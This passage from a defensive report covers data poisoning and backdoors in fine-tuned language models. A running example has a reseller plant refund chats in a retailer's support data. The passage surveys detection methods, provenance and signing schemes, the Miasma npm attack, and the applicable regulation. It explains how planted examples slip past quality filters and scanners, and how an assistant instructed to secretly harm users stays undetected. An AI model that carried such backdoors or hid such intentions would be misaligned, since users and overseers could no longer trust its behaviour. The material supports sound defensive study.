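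Formatting had a similarly large effect on meaningless machine-generated text. FineWeb accepted 91.9% of the pages in one version and 16.4% after Zhang and colleagues removed the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs.

They also tested data from three published poisoning attacks, each paired with a clean version of the same data. One attack used film reviews, one used code, and one used comparisons for preference tuning. Acceptance rates for poisoned and clean data never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests the pipelines accepted the poisoned version more often.

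These pipelines process web-scale data for base models and were not designed to find fraudulent refunds. The study also covers only public pipelines, so an AI company's private filters may be better. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a quality score as a security check. Such a score may not distinguish the reseller's text from that of the retailer's staff, because both write in complete sentences.

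People did much better than software at finding the defects. The three researchers who checked the 322 samples agreed almost perfectly about which were defective, with a kappa of 0.92. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is the maximum.) Six language models given the same written criteria agreed less well with the human verdicts, with kappas between 0.16 and 0.57. This is some of the best evidence for human review, but the conditions favoured the researchers, who had four precise questions to answer and knew that every sample came from a poisoning service.

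### Checking records against known facts

A filter can do better when it has something trustworthy to compare a record with. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a notice on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, summarises a *Nature Medicine* study by Alber and colleagues. They planted false medical information in a popular training dataset for language models and found that even a small amount could produce a harmful model. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the data raised the rate of harmful answers to adversarial prompts by 4.8% but didn't change scores on standard language tests.

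To defend against poisoning, Alber and colleagues checked answers against biomedical knowledge graphs, which are databases of established relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. The method caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. The guardrail models did much worse on agent traces. But the poisoning was again in web-scale training data, and the method checked the finished model's answers, not the training records. A hospital could use it to block a dangerous answer but would not learn from it which record had caused that answer.

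The idea is still useful for reviewing training data. The retailer can use its returns policy in place of a medical knowledge graph, and software can look for conversations in which staff departed from the policy. Suppose 600 of the 50,000 conversations ended in a refund without a receipt, and that 500 of these were honest goodwill gestures and 100 were planted by the reseller. Flagging all 600 would catch every planted conversation, but five out of six flags would be false alarms.

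Reading the 600 refund conversations would take 20 hours, less time than reading the random sample of 1,000, which would contain only two planted conversations on average. But to someone reading them one after another, the planted ones would still look like ordinary goodwill refunds. Sorting the conversations by product would help much more. If the retailer sells 400 product lines, the 500 honest refunds average just over one per line, so a line with more than 100 would stand out.

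A check like this doesn't depend on recognising any single conversation as malicious, which matters because clean-looking examples can combine with the rest of a dataset to form a backdoor. The check would also be hard for the reseller to avoid. Spreading the refunds across many products would hide them, but then the assistant wouldn't learn to make an exception for the product the reseller cares about.

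The method has two obvious limits. The retailer needs to know which product each conversation concerned and whether the customer had a receipt, and software that extracts this from free text will make mistakes. The retailer also has to think of checking refunds. A company can write such rules for decisions that cost it money, but probably not for every subject its assistant might discuss.

### Training a model to find the poison

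Some newer methods work without a rule about refunds or any other subject. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) uses the tendency of models to learn poisoned examples more easily than clean ones, which is common but not universal. A trigger is a simple, reliable clue to the answer, so the model's error on examples that contain it soon becomes small.

Their method, HARVEY, first trains a model on the whole dataset and marks the half with the smallest errors as suspicious. It then trains a second model to do better on the suspicious examples and worse on the others, sorts the data again using that model's errors, and repeats the process. The second model gradually learns the backdoor and very little else. Finally, HARVEY moves harmless examples out of the suspicious group and trains a final model on the data it classifies as clean.

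Zhao and Wressnegger tested this on image classifiers with six kinds of attack. HARVEY removed about 99.7% of the poisoned images on average and kept the attack success rate below 2% in every test on the two main datasets. Four rival methods each failed badly against at least one attack. The final models were nearly as accurate as models trained without any defence, even though about a third of the images HARVEY removed from the smaller dataset were harmless. Training took almost twice as long as normal.

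This is by far the strongest detection result discussed here, but it may not carry over to the retailer's data. In most of the tests, 10% of the images were poisoned, so the first suspicious half could be up to 20% poison. With 100 planted conversations among 50,000, the suspicious half would be at most 0.4% poison (100 of 25,000 conversations), which gives the second model much less to specialise in. An image classifier also makes one choice per image, while a model writing a support reply chooses many words, and some honest replies are very easy to learn because staff paste the same text every day. A test on language models with low poisoning rates would be needed to find out whether the result holds.

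### Reading intentions from many answers

In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) looks for traces of the model that wrote a set of answers. This matters to companies that train on model-written text, such as a vendor's synthetic conversations or their own assistant's logs.

In the main experiment, a chat model with 7 billion parameters answered everyday moral questions, such as what to do after receiving too much change in a shop. It answered once with ordinary instructions and once with hidden instructions to secretly want to harm the user but act helpfully. Amram removed any answers that looked suspicious, then tested whether anything in the remaining answers still showed which instructions the model had received.

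The detector is a base model that hasn't been through chat training. It receives the question q after a description of one of two assistants. Description A is of an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user, and description B is of an ordinary assistant. The score for an answer x is:

log P(x | A, q) − log P(x | B, q)

A positive score means the base model assigns the answer a higher probability after description A. One answer is usually only weak evidence, so Amram adds up the scores of 30 answers.

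With 30 answers, this method reached an AUC of 0.94, meaning a batch from the secretly harmful assistant had a 94% chance of scoring higher than a batch from the ordinary one. Guessing would give 0.5. When Amram instead asked chat models directly which assistant wrote the answers, GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 and the model that wrote them scored 0.36. The method still reached 0.82 with a base model from a different family, so a company might not need the base model behind the system that wrote its data.

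The direct questions failed because the answers themselves were harmless. Amram checked many of them and also found it very hard to see any secret intention. The method therefore appears to detect something ordinary reading can't.

It requires a good guess about what to look for. When Amram replaced the specific description with a general one about a hidden intention, the score mostly showed whether the model had received any special instructions. An assistant told to love owls looked just as suspicious, though it had nothing to hide. In a harder test with six possible sets of instructions, the base model picked the right one 56% of the time from 30 answers, compared with 17% for guessing. All the intentions came from instructions rather than training.

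The method also needs batches of answers by the same author. A retailer could test 30 conversations from one vendor, but it wouldn't know which of its own 50,000 conversations to group together. In the reseller's case there may be nothing to find, because honest employees wrote the replies.

### Finding a trait without knowing what it is

*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies subliminal learning, an effect first reported by Cloud and colleagues, in which a model picks up a trait from data that doesn't visibly contain it. The paper's method removes the need for a guess by examining changes in a model's weights instead of the records themselves.

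Suppose a company has several datasets for different tasks, all written by the same teacher model. It fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each and records how the weights changed. If the teacher has a hidden trait, every copy should move in the trait's direction by about the same amount, while the changes that serve a particular task should vary from one dataset to the next. The method estimates the trait's direction from:

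S⁻¹ · Δ̄

Here Δ̄ is the average change in the weights, and S measures how much the changes differ between datasets. In simple cases, this means dividing each direction's average change by its variance. For example, a trait that moves the weights by 1 on average with a variance of 0.01 would get a value of 100, while a useful skill that moves them by 5 with a variance of 9 would get about 0.56. The trait stands out even though its average effect on the weights is five times smaller.

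Egan and colleagues tested this on preferences for particular animals in a model with 7 billion parameters. They used ten kinds of data, including number sequences, code and news summaries, and estimated the direction from nine of them. Removing that direction from the model trained on the tenth suppressed the preference without hurting performance on any task they measured. Exaggerating the direction made the model bring up the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so an investigator who didn't know the trait could identify it by reading the answers.

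This could help a company that buys several synthetic datasets from one vendor. It is less useful for the retailer, which has one dataset with a problem in 0.2% of the records. The method always returns a direction, even when no trait exists, so a person still has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues also leave the study of backdoors to future work. A trait that appears only with a trigger may not meet their assumption that the trait shows up consistently across tasks.

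### Testing the model as well as the data

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that some poisoned data survived all 11 data-level defences tested, and recommends also auditing models after training.

The retailer can do this simple audit because it has a complete list of its products. Software could pose as a customer without a receipt and ask the trained assistant for a refund 50 times for each of the 400 product lines, or 20,000 times in total. Suppose the assistant normally waives the receipt in 5% of cases but does so in 20% for the reseller's product. If the retailer flags every line with at least seven waived receipts, it has about a 90% chance of flagging the reseller's product, and it will also flag about five others by chance. Another few hundred tests on each flagged line would usually distinguish the reseller's product from the others.

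This audit works without anyone recognising a planted conversation, but only because the trigger is on a list the retailer can go through. If the reseller had used an unusual phrase instead of a product name, all 20,000 tests could come back normal.

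## Provenance records and how they are used

If the audit of the 400 product lines flags the reseller's product, the retailer has to find the conversations that taught the assistant to waive the receipt, work out who wrote them, and check whether other models trained on them. The training file won't help much because the formatting script reduced each conversation to a message and a reply. A conversation's provenance record can provide this information if the retailer started the record when the conversation came in.

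### What to store

*Data Provenance*, a short guide from the American research organisation RAND, also has origin tracking start when data enters a company's systems. The table shows an invented record for one of the reseller's chats.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | 31877 |
| Customer account | C-20418, opened two days before the chat |
| Payment card and delivery address | Codes P-77 and A-310 |
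| Channel and time | Website chat, March 4, 2026, 14:12 |
| Author of the message | Customer |
| Author of the reply | Staff account S-112, without an AI draft |
| Outside material | One photograph, attached by the customer |
| Decision | Refund on product line 233, no receipt |
| Returns policy in force | Version 7 |
| Hash of the original | 8c41… |
| First change | Script 3.2 removed personal data on March 8, new hash 51fe… |
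| Second change | Script 1.8 formatted the text on March 9, new hash d207… |
| Approval | J. Moreno, April 2, read a sample of the batch but not this chat |
| Used in | Dataset 2026-Q2, assistant version 5 |

The codes for the card and the address preserve evidence of a common author that removing personal data would destroy. The retailer can compute each code from a secret key and the card number or address. The same address always gives the same code, so the data team can see that several accounts share an address without seeing the address itself. Without the key, someone with a list of codes could work out the card numbers by trying every possible number, because card numbers follow a known pattern. European privacy law still treats these codes as personal data, so the retailer should keep them apart from the training text and limit who can search them.

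The approval entry states which kind of check took place. Without it, someone might later assume that Moreno had read the chat.

Provenance records also need protection. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and other security agencies, warns that an attacker who modifies metadata, the information about where data came from and how it was collected, endangers the AI system that relies on it.

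### Hashes, signatures and append-only logs

A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 characters. Even a tiny change to the text produces an unrelated hash. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different texts with the same hash. If the retailer stores the hash of each conversation it approves, the training software can compute the hash again and reject any conversation that has changed.

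Comparing hashes works well when content changes between approval and training. Some web datasets, for example, contain links instead of copies, so someone who buys an expired web address can replace the content behind the link. The NSA guidance puts the cost of an effective attack on one large image collection as low as US$60. The replaced content won't match a hash taken when the curator first listed the page. The retailer would need the same protection if its dataset contained links to suppliers' online manuals.

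A hash doesn't show who computed it, so an attacker who can alter both the conversation and the stored hash can make them match. A digital signature prevents this. The approver's software uses a private key, which only the approver should have, to produce a signature for the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key produced the signature and that the text hasn't changed since. But an attacker who steals the private key or the approver's account can produce signatures that pass the same check.

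An append-only log is a list to which people can add entries but can't quietly change or remove old ones. One way to build it is to include each entry's hash in the next:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, rᵢ is the new entry, and hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash. If someone alters entry 40, its hash and all later hashes change. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute them, so the retailer should regularly give the latest hash to an outsider, such as its auditor. The log should contain hashes and codes, with the conversations stored elsewhere, so that the retailer can still delete a customer's text.

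*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) combines these tools in a system called VAMP. The creator of a dataset signs a manifest containing a description of the dataset and its hashes, and a company checks the manifest before training. VAMP does the same for the training software and the finished model. For large datasets, it can hash consecutive chunks of fixed length. This is efficient, but if the retailer deletes one conversation near the beginning, all the later text moves and nearly every hash after it changes. Hashing each conversation separately avoids this problem.

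Stokes and colleagues present VAMP as a way to prevent data poisoning, in contrast to statistical detectors, which miss some poisoned data and flag some clean data. VAMP can prevent someone from secretly altering a dataset after its creator has signed it. It can't stop the reseller from supplying malicious chats, because they are already malicious when they arrive and nobody alters them afterwards.

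### Trust levels

The retailer can still use the record to decide how much checking a conversation needs. An illustrative scheme might look like this:

| Who could have influenced the text | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Only named staff, such as those who write example conversations | Normal review |
| Staff and customers with a long purchase history | Normal review and a limit per customer |
| New customers, suppliers, web pages and outside tools | Three-month wait, a stricter limit, and a check of every refund |
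| Unknown | Not used for training |

A conversation should get the level of the least trusted person or source that influenced it. The reseller's chats contain replies from honest employees, but the reseller persuaded them to write those replies, so the third row applies. An agent's trace gets the level of the least trusted web page the agent opened. If an AI system rewrites a supplier's manual as an internal guide, the guide keeps the manual's level until somebody checks its contents.

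The NSA guidance recommends using only authoritative sources where possible. A support desk can't follow this strictly, because an assistant that never trains on chats with new customers will be bad at helping them. RAND suggests scoring sources by signals such as citation counts and institutional affiliation. This might work for medical articles, but it doesn't help assess a customer who reports a leaking kettle.

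A patient attacker can also earn trust. The reseller could open accounts, buy something cheap with each, and wait a year before asking for a refund. The extra level of checking then makes the attack slower and more expensive but doesn't stop it.

### Limits on accounts

A limit of five training records per account would force the reseller to use at least 20 accounts to plant 100 conversations. The limit would have no effect if the reseller already planned to plant one conversation from each of 100 accounts.

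The codes for cards and addresses make the limit more useful because the retailer can apply it across all accounts that share a card or address. Suppose the reseller used 100 accounts but only four delivery addresses. A limit of five records per address would admit 20 of the 100 chats. That is below the thresholds in most of the experiments, though some random selections of 22 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor.

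A limit like this also rejects some honest conversations, since students in one hall of residence may share an address. This does little harm, because the retailer only leaves a few chats out of the training data. Refusing to serve those students would be much worse, so the retailer shouldn't use the same rule to block accounts.

### From one bad conversation to the rest

A perfect reviewer who reads 1,000 conversations finds two of the 100 planted ones on average, and deleting only those two achieves almost nothing. With the provenance record, the reviewer can trace each find to its address and then to the other conversations from that address. If the planted conversations are divided equally among the four addresses, the first find leads to 25 of them. The second has about a 76% chance of coming from a different address, so the two finds together lead to about 44 on average.

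That still leaves 56 planted chats, enough for several of the backdoors in the experiments, so the data team should also search by other fields. All 100 chats ended in a refund on the same product line without a receipt, and a search for that combination would return them and perhaps one chat from an honest customer. The address codes would then help confirm that the refunds came from a single scheme rather than a faulty batch of kettles.

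The retailer should move the suspicious conversations out of the training data but keep a locked copy, which it needs to understand the attack and to test whether the next model is clean.

The data team also has to follow the record forwards. Stokes and colleagues describe provenance as a graph that a company can trace in either direction, from a model back to its sources or from a source to everything made with it. Suppose dataset 2026-Q2 trained assistant version 5, and 6,000 of that assistant's answers went into the next quarter's dataset, which trained version 6. Version 6 is then affected too, even if the data team kept all the reseller's chats out of its dataset, and so is any smaller model that learned from version 5. To find these models, the retailer has to record which version of the assistant wrote each answer, because a label such as "AI-written" wouldn't distinguish version 5's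 answers from those of earlier, clean versions.

If the retailer rents its assistant from a vendor that pools data, the vendor has to do this tracing. The retailer can't see which shops' conversations trained the model, so it depends on the vendor to tell all 200 customers.

### Testing one source at a time

The methods so far require somebody to notice a bad conversation first. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues proposed a way to look for a bad source without one in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017). They group the training data by origin, such as the device or account it came from, and train one model with a group and another without it. They then compare the two on a test set:

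effect of source g = score with all sources − score without g

If the score is higher without the group, they drop the group. This method is attractive because nobody has to recognise any single record as malicious. For the vendor with 200 shops, testing each shop once would take 201 training runs, though training small LoRA add-ons would reduce the compute each run needs.

The method misses a backdoor if the trigger is absent from the test set. The poisoned and clean models give equally good answers to every question, so the measured effect of the bad source is zero. The method also does badly when the trigger is rare. If two out of 1,000 test conversations concern the reseller's product and the poisoned model gets both wrong, its score falls by 0.2 percentage points. With scores around 90%, chance alone moves the score on a test of that size by about one point.

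A test set drawn from the retailer's own conversations can even make training on the reseller's chats appear to improve the assistant. The test set may include some of those chats, in which the recorded reply grants the refund, and the poisoned model would match those replies better than a clean one.

The choice of groups also matters. If the retailer groups its data by sales region and the reseller planted 25 chats in each of four regions, removing one region leaves 75 planted chats. Both models might then have the backdoor, in which case the comparison would show no difference. Grouping by linked accounts or product line keeps more of the planted chats together.

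Results also vary randomly between training runs. In *SilentCall*, changing only the random seed could determine whether a backdoor worked reliably, so the retailer would need to train each version several times before attributing a difference between versions to a source.

The retailer can improve the test by asking both models about what the suspicious group has in common. If the group contains unusually many refunds on product line 233, a few hundred refund requests for that line will reveal more than thousands of ordinary questions. This works only if the record has a field for the shared feature, so it won't help if the trigger is a turn of phrase that nobody recorded.

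### A true origin and malicious content

On June 1, 2026, attackers published malicious versions of software packages, and those versions carried valid provenance. The attack, known as Miasma, involved software rather than training data, but it shows that a valid provenance record doesn't guarantee that the content is safe.

The packages belonged to Red Hat, a software company, and the attackers published them on npm, a public registry where developers download JavaScript code. Microsoft (2026) counted 32 affected packages across more than 90 versions. The malware stole passwords and access keys from developers' machines and cloud services. Microsoft confirms that the packages carried "authentic provenance signatures", because the attackers had used Red Hat's legitimate publishing process.

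According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), the attack began on May 29 with a malicious code editor extension, which the attackers used to take over an account on GitHub, where Red Hat kept the code. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) reconstructs what followed. Changes to the main version of the code had to pass review, so the attackers created temporary copies, called branches, and added a fake release script to each. The branches that BoostSecurity recovered lasted between one and 73 seconds.

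Before accepting a package, npm checked which organisation and code repository it came from and what the release script was called, but not which branch it came from. npm's publishing system then generated a signed provenance statement that correctly named the temporary branch. Anyone who read the statement could have seen that the package didn't come from a normal release, but according to BoostSecurity, nothing checked the statement.

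BoostSecurity published its analysis while the attack was still under way and inferred npm's settings from which releases succeeded. Other analysts agree on the main point. The SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring group, also reports valid provenance and explains that the real publishing process had run steps the attackers inserted. (Microsoft adds that the malware could spread to other packages using forged provenance, so some of the later records may have been false.)

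Red Hat found that none of its products contained the malicious versions and closed the incident on June 17. However, the packages together had about 80,000 downloads a week, according to SANS.

A stricter rule could have stopped these releases. BoostSecurity recommends accepting a package only if its provenance names a protected release branch. The retailer can similarly have its training software reject any conversation whose provenance record has a missing approval or an unknown author. The NSA guidance also recommends stopping a training run if the database fails its certificate check.

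But the provenance records for the reseller's chats may contain nothing suspicious. The account was real, the employee wrote the reply, the hashes match and Moreno approved the batch. A provenance record helps the retailer find related conversations and undo the damage, but it can't show whether the customer was honest.

### Going back to a clean model

When the retailer discovers the planted chats, it first needs to stop the bad refunds, and the quickest way is to return to the last version of the assistant trained without those chats. The retailer can find that version in the provenance record, but it may be old. If the reseller began planting chats a year ago, the last clean version may still tell customers they have twelve months to return a faulty kettle, when the limit is now six. The retailer could use the old version for ordinary questions and send refund requests to staff until a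 new version is ready.

A company can go back only if it has kept the base model, each version of the dataset, the training settings, the random seeds, and the finished assistants with their test results. The text of 50,000 conversations takes up little space, and so does a LoRA add-on. A company that fine-tunes through a vendor may not be able to keep the base model, and the vendor may withdraw it.

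The retailer should then remove the planted chats and every affected assistant's answers from the training data, and train again from the base model. Starting from version 5 would take less training, but backdoors in the ServiceNow experiments survived routine training on clean data. Afterwards, the data team can compare the new assistant with version 5 on requests about the reseller's product. If version 5 waives the receipt in 60 of 300 requests (20%) and the new assistant in 15 of 300 (5%), the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

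Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen records from a finished model without full retraining. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk et al., 2024) tested several practical methods on image classifiers and language models and found that they didn't remove the effects of poisoning, even with a fairly large amount of computation. Newer methods may do better, but the retailer would still have to know which records to remove, and at that point retraining a small add-on is practical.

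Other methods don't require provenance records. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. This method disturbs a model's internal activity in ways that provoke bad behaviour and trains it to behave well anyway. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which training on provocative prompts alone made backdoors harder to detect.

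### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

If the retailer doesn't know whether its assistant has a backdoor, it could try Microsoft's scanner, which looks for likely triggers in text the model has memorised. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the method and report how well it worked.

To draw out this text, the scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing words, looks for fragments that recur in the outputs, and gives each fragment x a score:

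L(x) = average over test prompts of [ γ·A + δ·E + ζ·D ]

A is the attention from the rest of the prompt to the fragment, which measures how strongly the fragment influences the processing of the words after it. E is mainly the randomness of the model's output, and D falls as the model's normal answer becomes less probable. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part. A real trigger tends to score low because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt and then produces the attacker's output with little variation. The scanner keeps the ten lowest-scoring fragments and tests whether any changes the model's behaviour.

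| Models | Number tested | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with one fixed output | 41 | 36 |
| Backdoor that adds security holes to code | 6 | 5 |
| No backdoor | 13 | 0 |

These are good results, especially as the scanner doesn't need the training data. It also doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because parts of a trigger often work. In one of the six code models, it found a working trigger that looked nothing like the original. But 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, a test of 13 clean models would produce no false alarms about 5% of the time.

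Bullwinkel and colleagues emphasise that the scanner needs no knowledge of the attacker's aim, but this is true only of the search for fragments. The last step used a different test for each kind of backdoor. For fixed outputs, the team measured how similar the model's answers became, and for code, it used software that detects security holes. The retailer would need its own test for overly generous refunds, so it would already have to suspect a problem with refunds.

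The researchers also concentrated on triggers with fixed wording. They warn that an attacker could use a trigger that depends on context, or train the model to ignore inexact versions of a trigger. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers inserted as "fingerprints", which developers use to identify their models. It recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the assumption that a backdoored model will leak its poisoned examples, using a model whose backdoor was triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional series. Only one of 512 short, unprompted outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output wouldn't have activated it. The test used one sampling setting and not the scanner's full search, so it doesn't show that the scanner would have failed. The result suggests that a trigger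 defined by a style or subject leaks much less than a fixed phrase.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test for *ToxScreen*, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean model. Three methods that search for a trigger by gradually improving a piece of text found general-purpose jailbreaks but never the real trigger.

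Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 candidate words one by one and found the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. But they had included the real trigger among the candidates and placed each candidate where the trigger had been during training. The result shows that a trigger stands out once somebody tries it, which supports the retailer's plan to test all 400 product lines. Still, Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably reveals every backdoor.

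Detectors may also perform worse on real models than on test models. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, by Yan, Mo and colleagues, examines detectors that do well on standard benchmarks. According to Hughes and colleagues' summary, it shows that detection depends heavily on how intensively the attacker trained the backdoor.

A company can also monitor a model's internal activity while it runs. In *Compositional Threat Analysis*, simple classifiers called probes read this activity and detected, with an AUC above 0.99, when test models were about to misbehave. This didn't require knowing the trigger. But the probes might not work on another kind of model or against an attacker who had trained the backdoor to evade them. Polite generosity may also look quite different from the misbehaviour in those tests.

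### Official guidance and the law

Security agencies and standards bodies recommend much of what the retailer would need, but most of their recommendations are voluntary. The NSA, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on May 22, 2025. RAND's guide covers similar topics more briefly. The US standards institute NIST describes poisoning in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and OWASP, a non-profit software-security group, includes it in its 2025 list of ten risks for language-model applications. The European Union's AI Act is the only binding text in the comparison.

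| Text | Main points on training data | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| NSA and partners | Signed, append-only record of origins and changes; hashes; a signature from whoever makes each revision | Voluntary |
| RAND | Origin tracking, metadata, hashes, signatures, a list of the model's components | Voluntary |
| NIST | Types of poisoning attack and known defences | Voluntary |
| OWASP | Tracking of origins and changes, dataset versions, checks on data vendors | Voluntary |
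| AI Act, Article 10 | Management of training data, including its origin and preparation | Binding for providers of high-risk systems |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Measures against data poisoning and biased feedback loops | Binding for providers of high-risk systems |

The NSA guidance is the most useful of these for a company that only fine-tunes. Its advice on digital signatures explicitly covers fine-tuning and preference-tuning data, and it recommends treating user feedback with the same care as other training data. It suggests that companies consider asking data and model suppliers for a formal certificate that their products contain no known compromised data. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says only that federal agencies, defence firms and operators of critical infrastructure are "encouraged" to review the guidance. A customer could make parts of the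 guidance binding by writing them into a contract.

Two pieces of the agencies' advice look weak in light of the experiments. They recommend adding enough clean data to outnumber poisoned examples when there are few of them. But when Souly and colleagues made their datasets a hundred times larger, the number of poisoned examples needed for a backdoor barely changed, and Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can strengthen a backdoor. Both studies appeared after the guidance. The agencies also say that slow changes in a model's performance more likely come from ordinary drift, and sudden ones from an attack. But the effects of a reseller planting a few chats a week, or of a feedback loop that takes ten rounds to grow, would look like drift.

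Articles 10 and 15 of the AI Act apply to high-risk systems, such as tools for choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. A support assistant that grants refunds on kettles would not normally be high-risk, so the articles wouldn't currently bind the retailer. Privacy law would still govern its use of customers' chats.

The two articles can apply to a company even if it started from someone else's base model. If the retailer fine-tuned a model on old job applications and used it under its own name to rank candidates, it would probably count as the provider of a high-risk system. It would then need to account for where its training data came from and take appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning. Neither article specifies hashes, signatures or a record for every training example, so the company would have some freedom in how to comply.

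These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, but an amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new date for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, is August 2, 2028.
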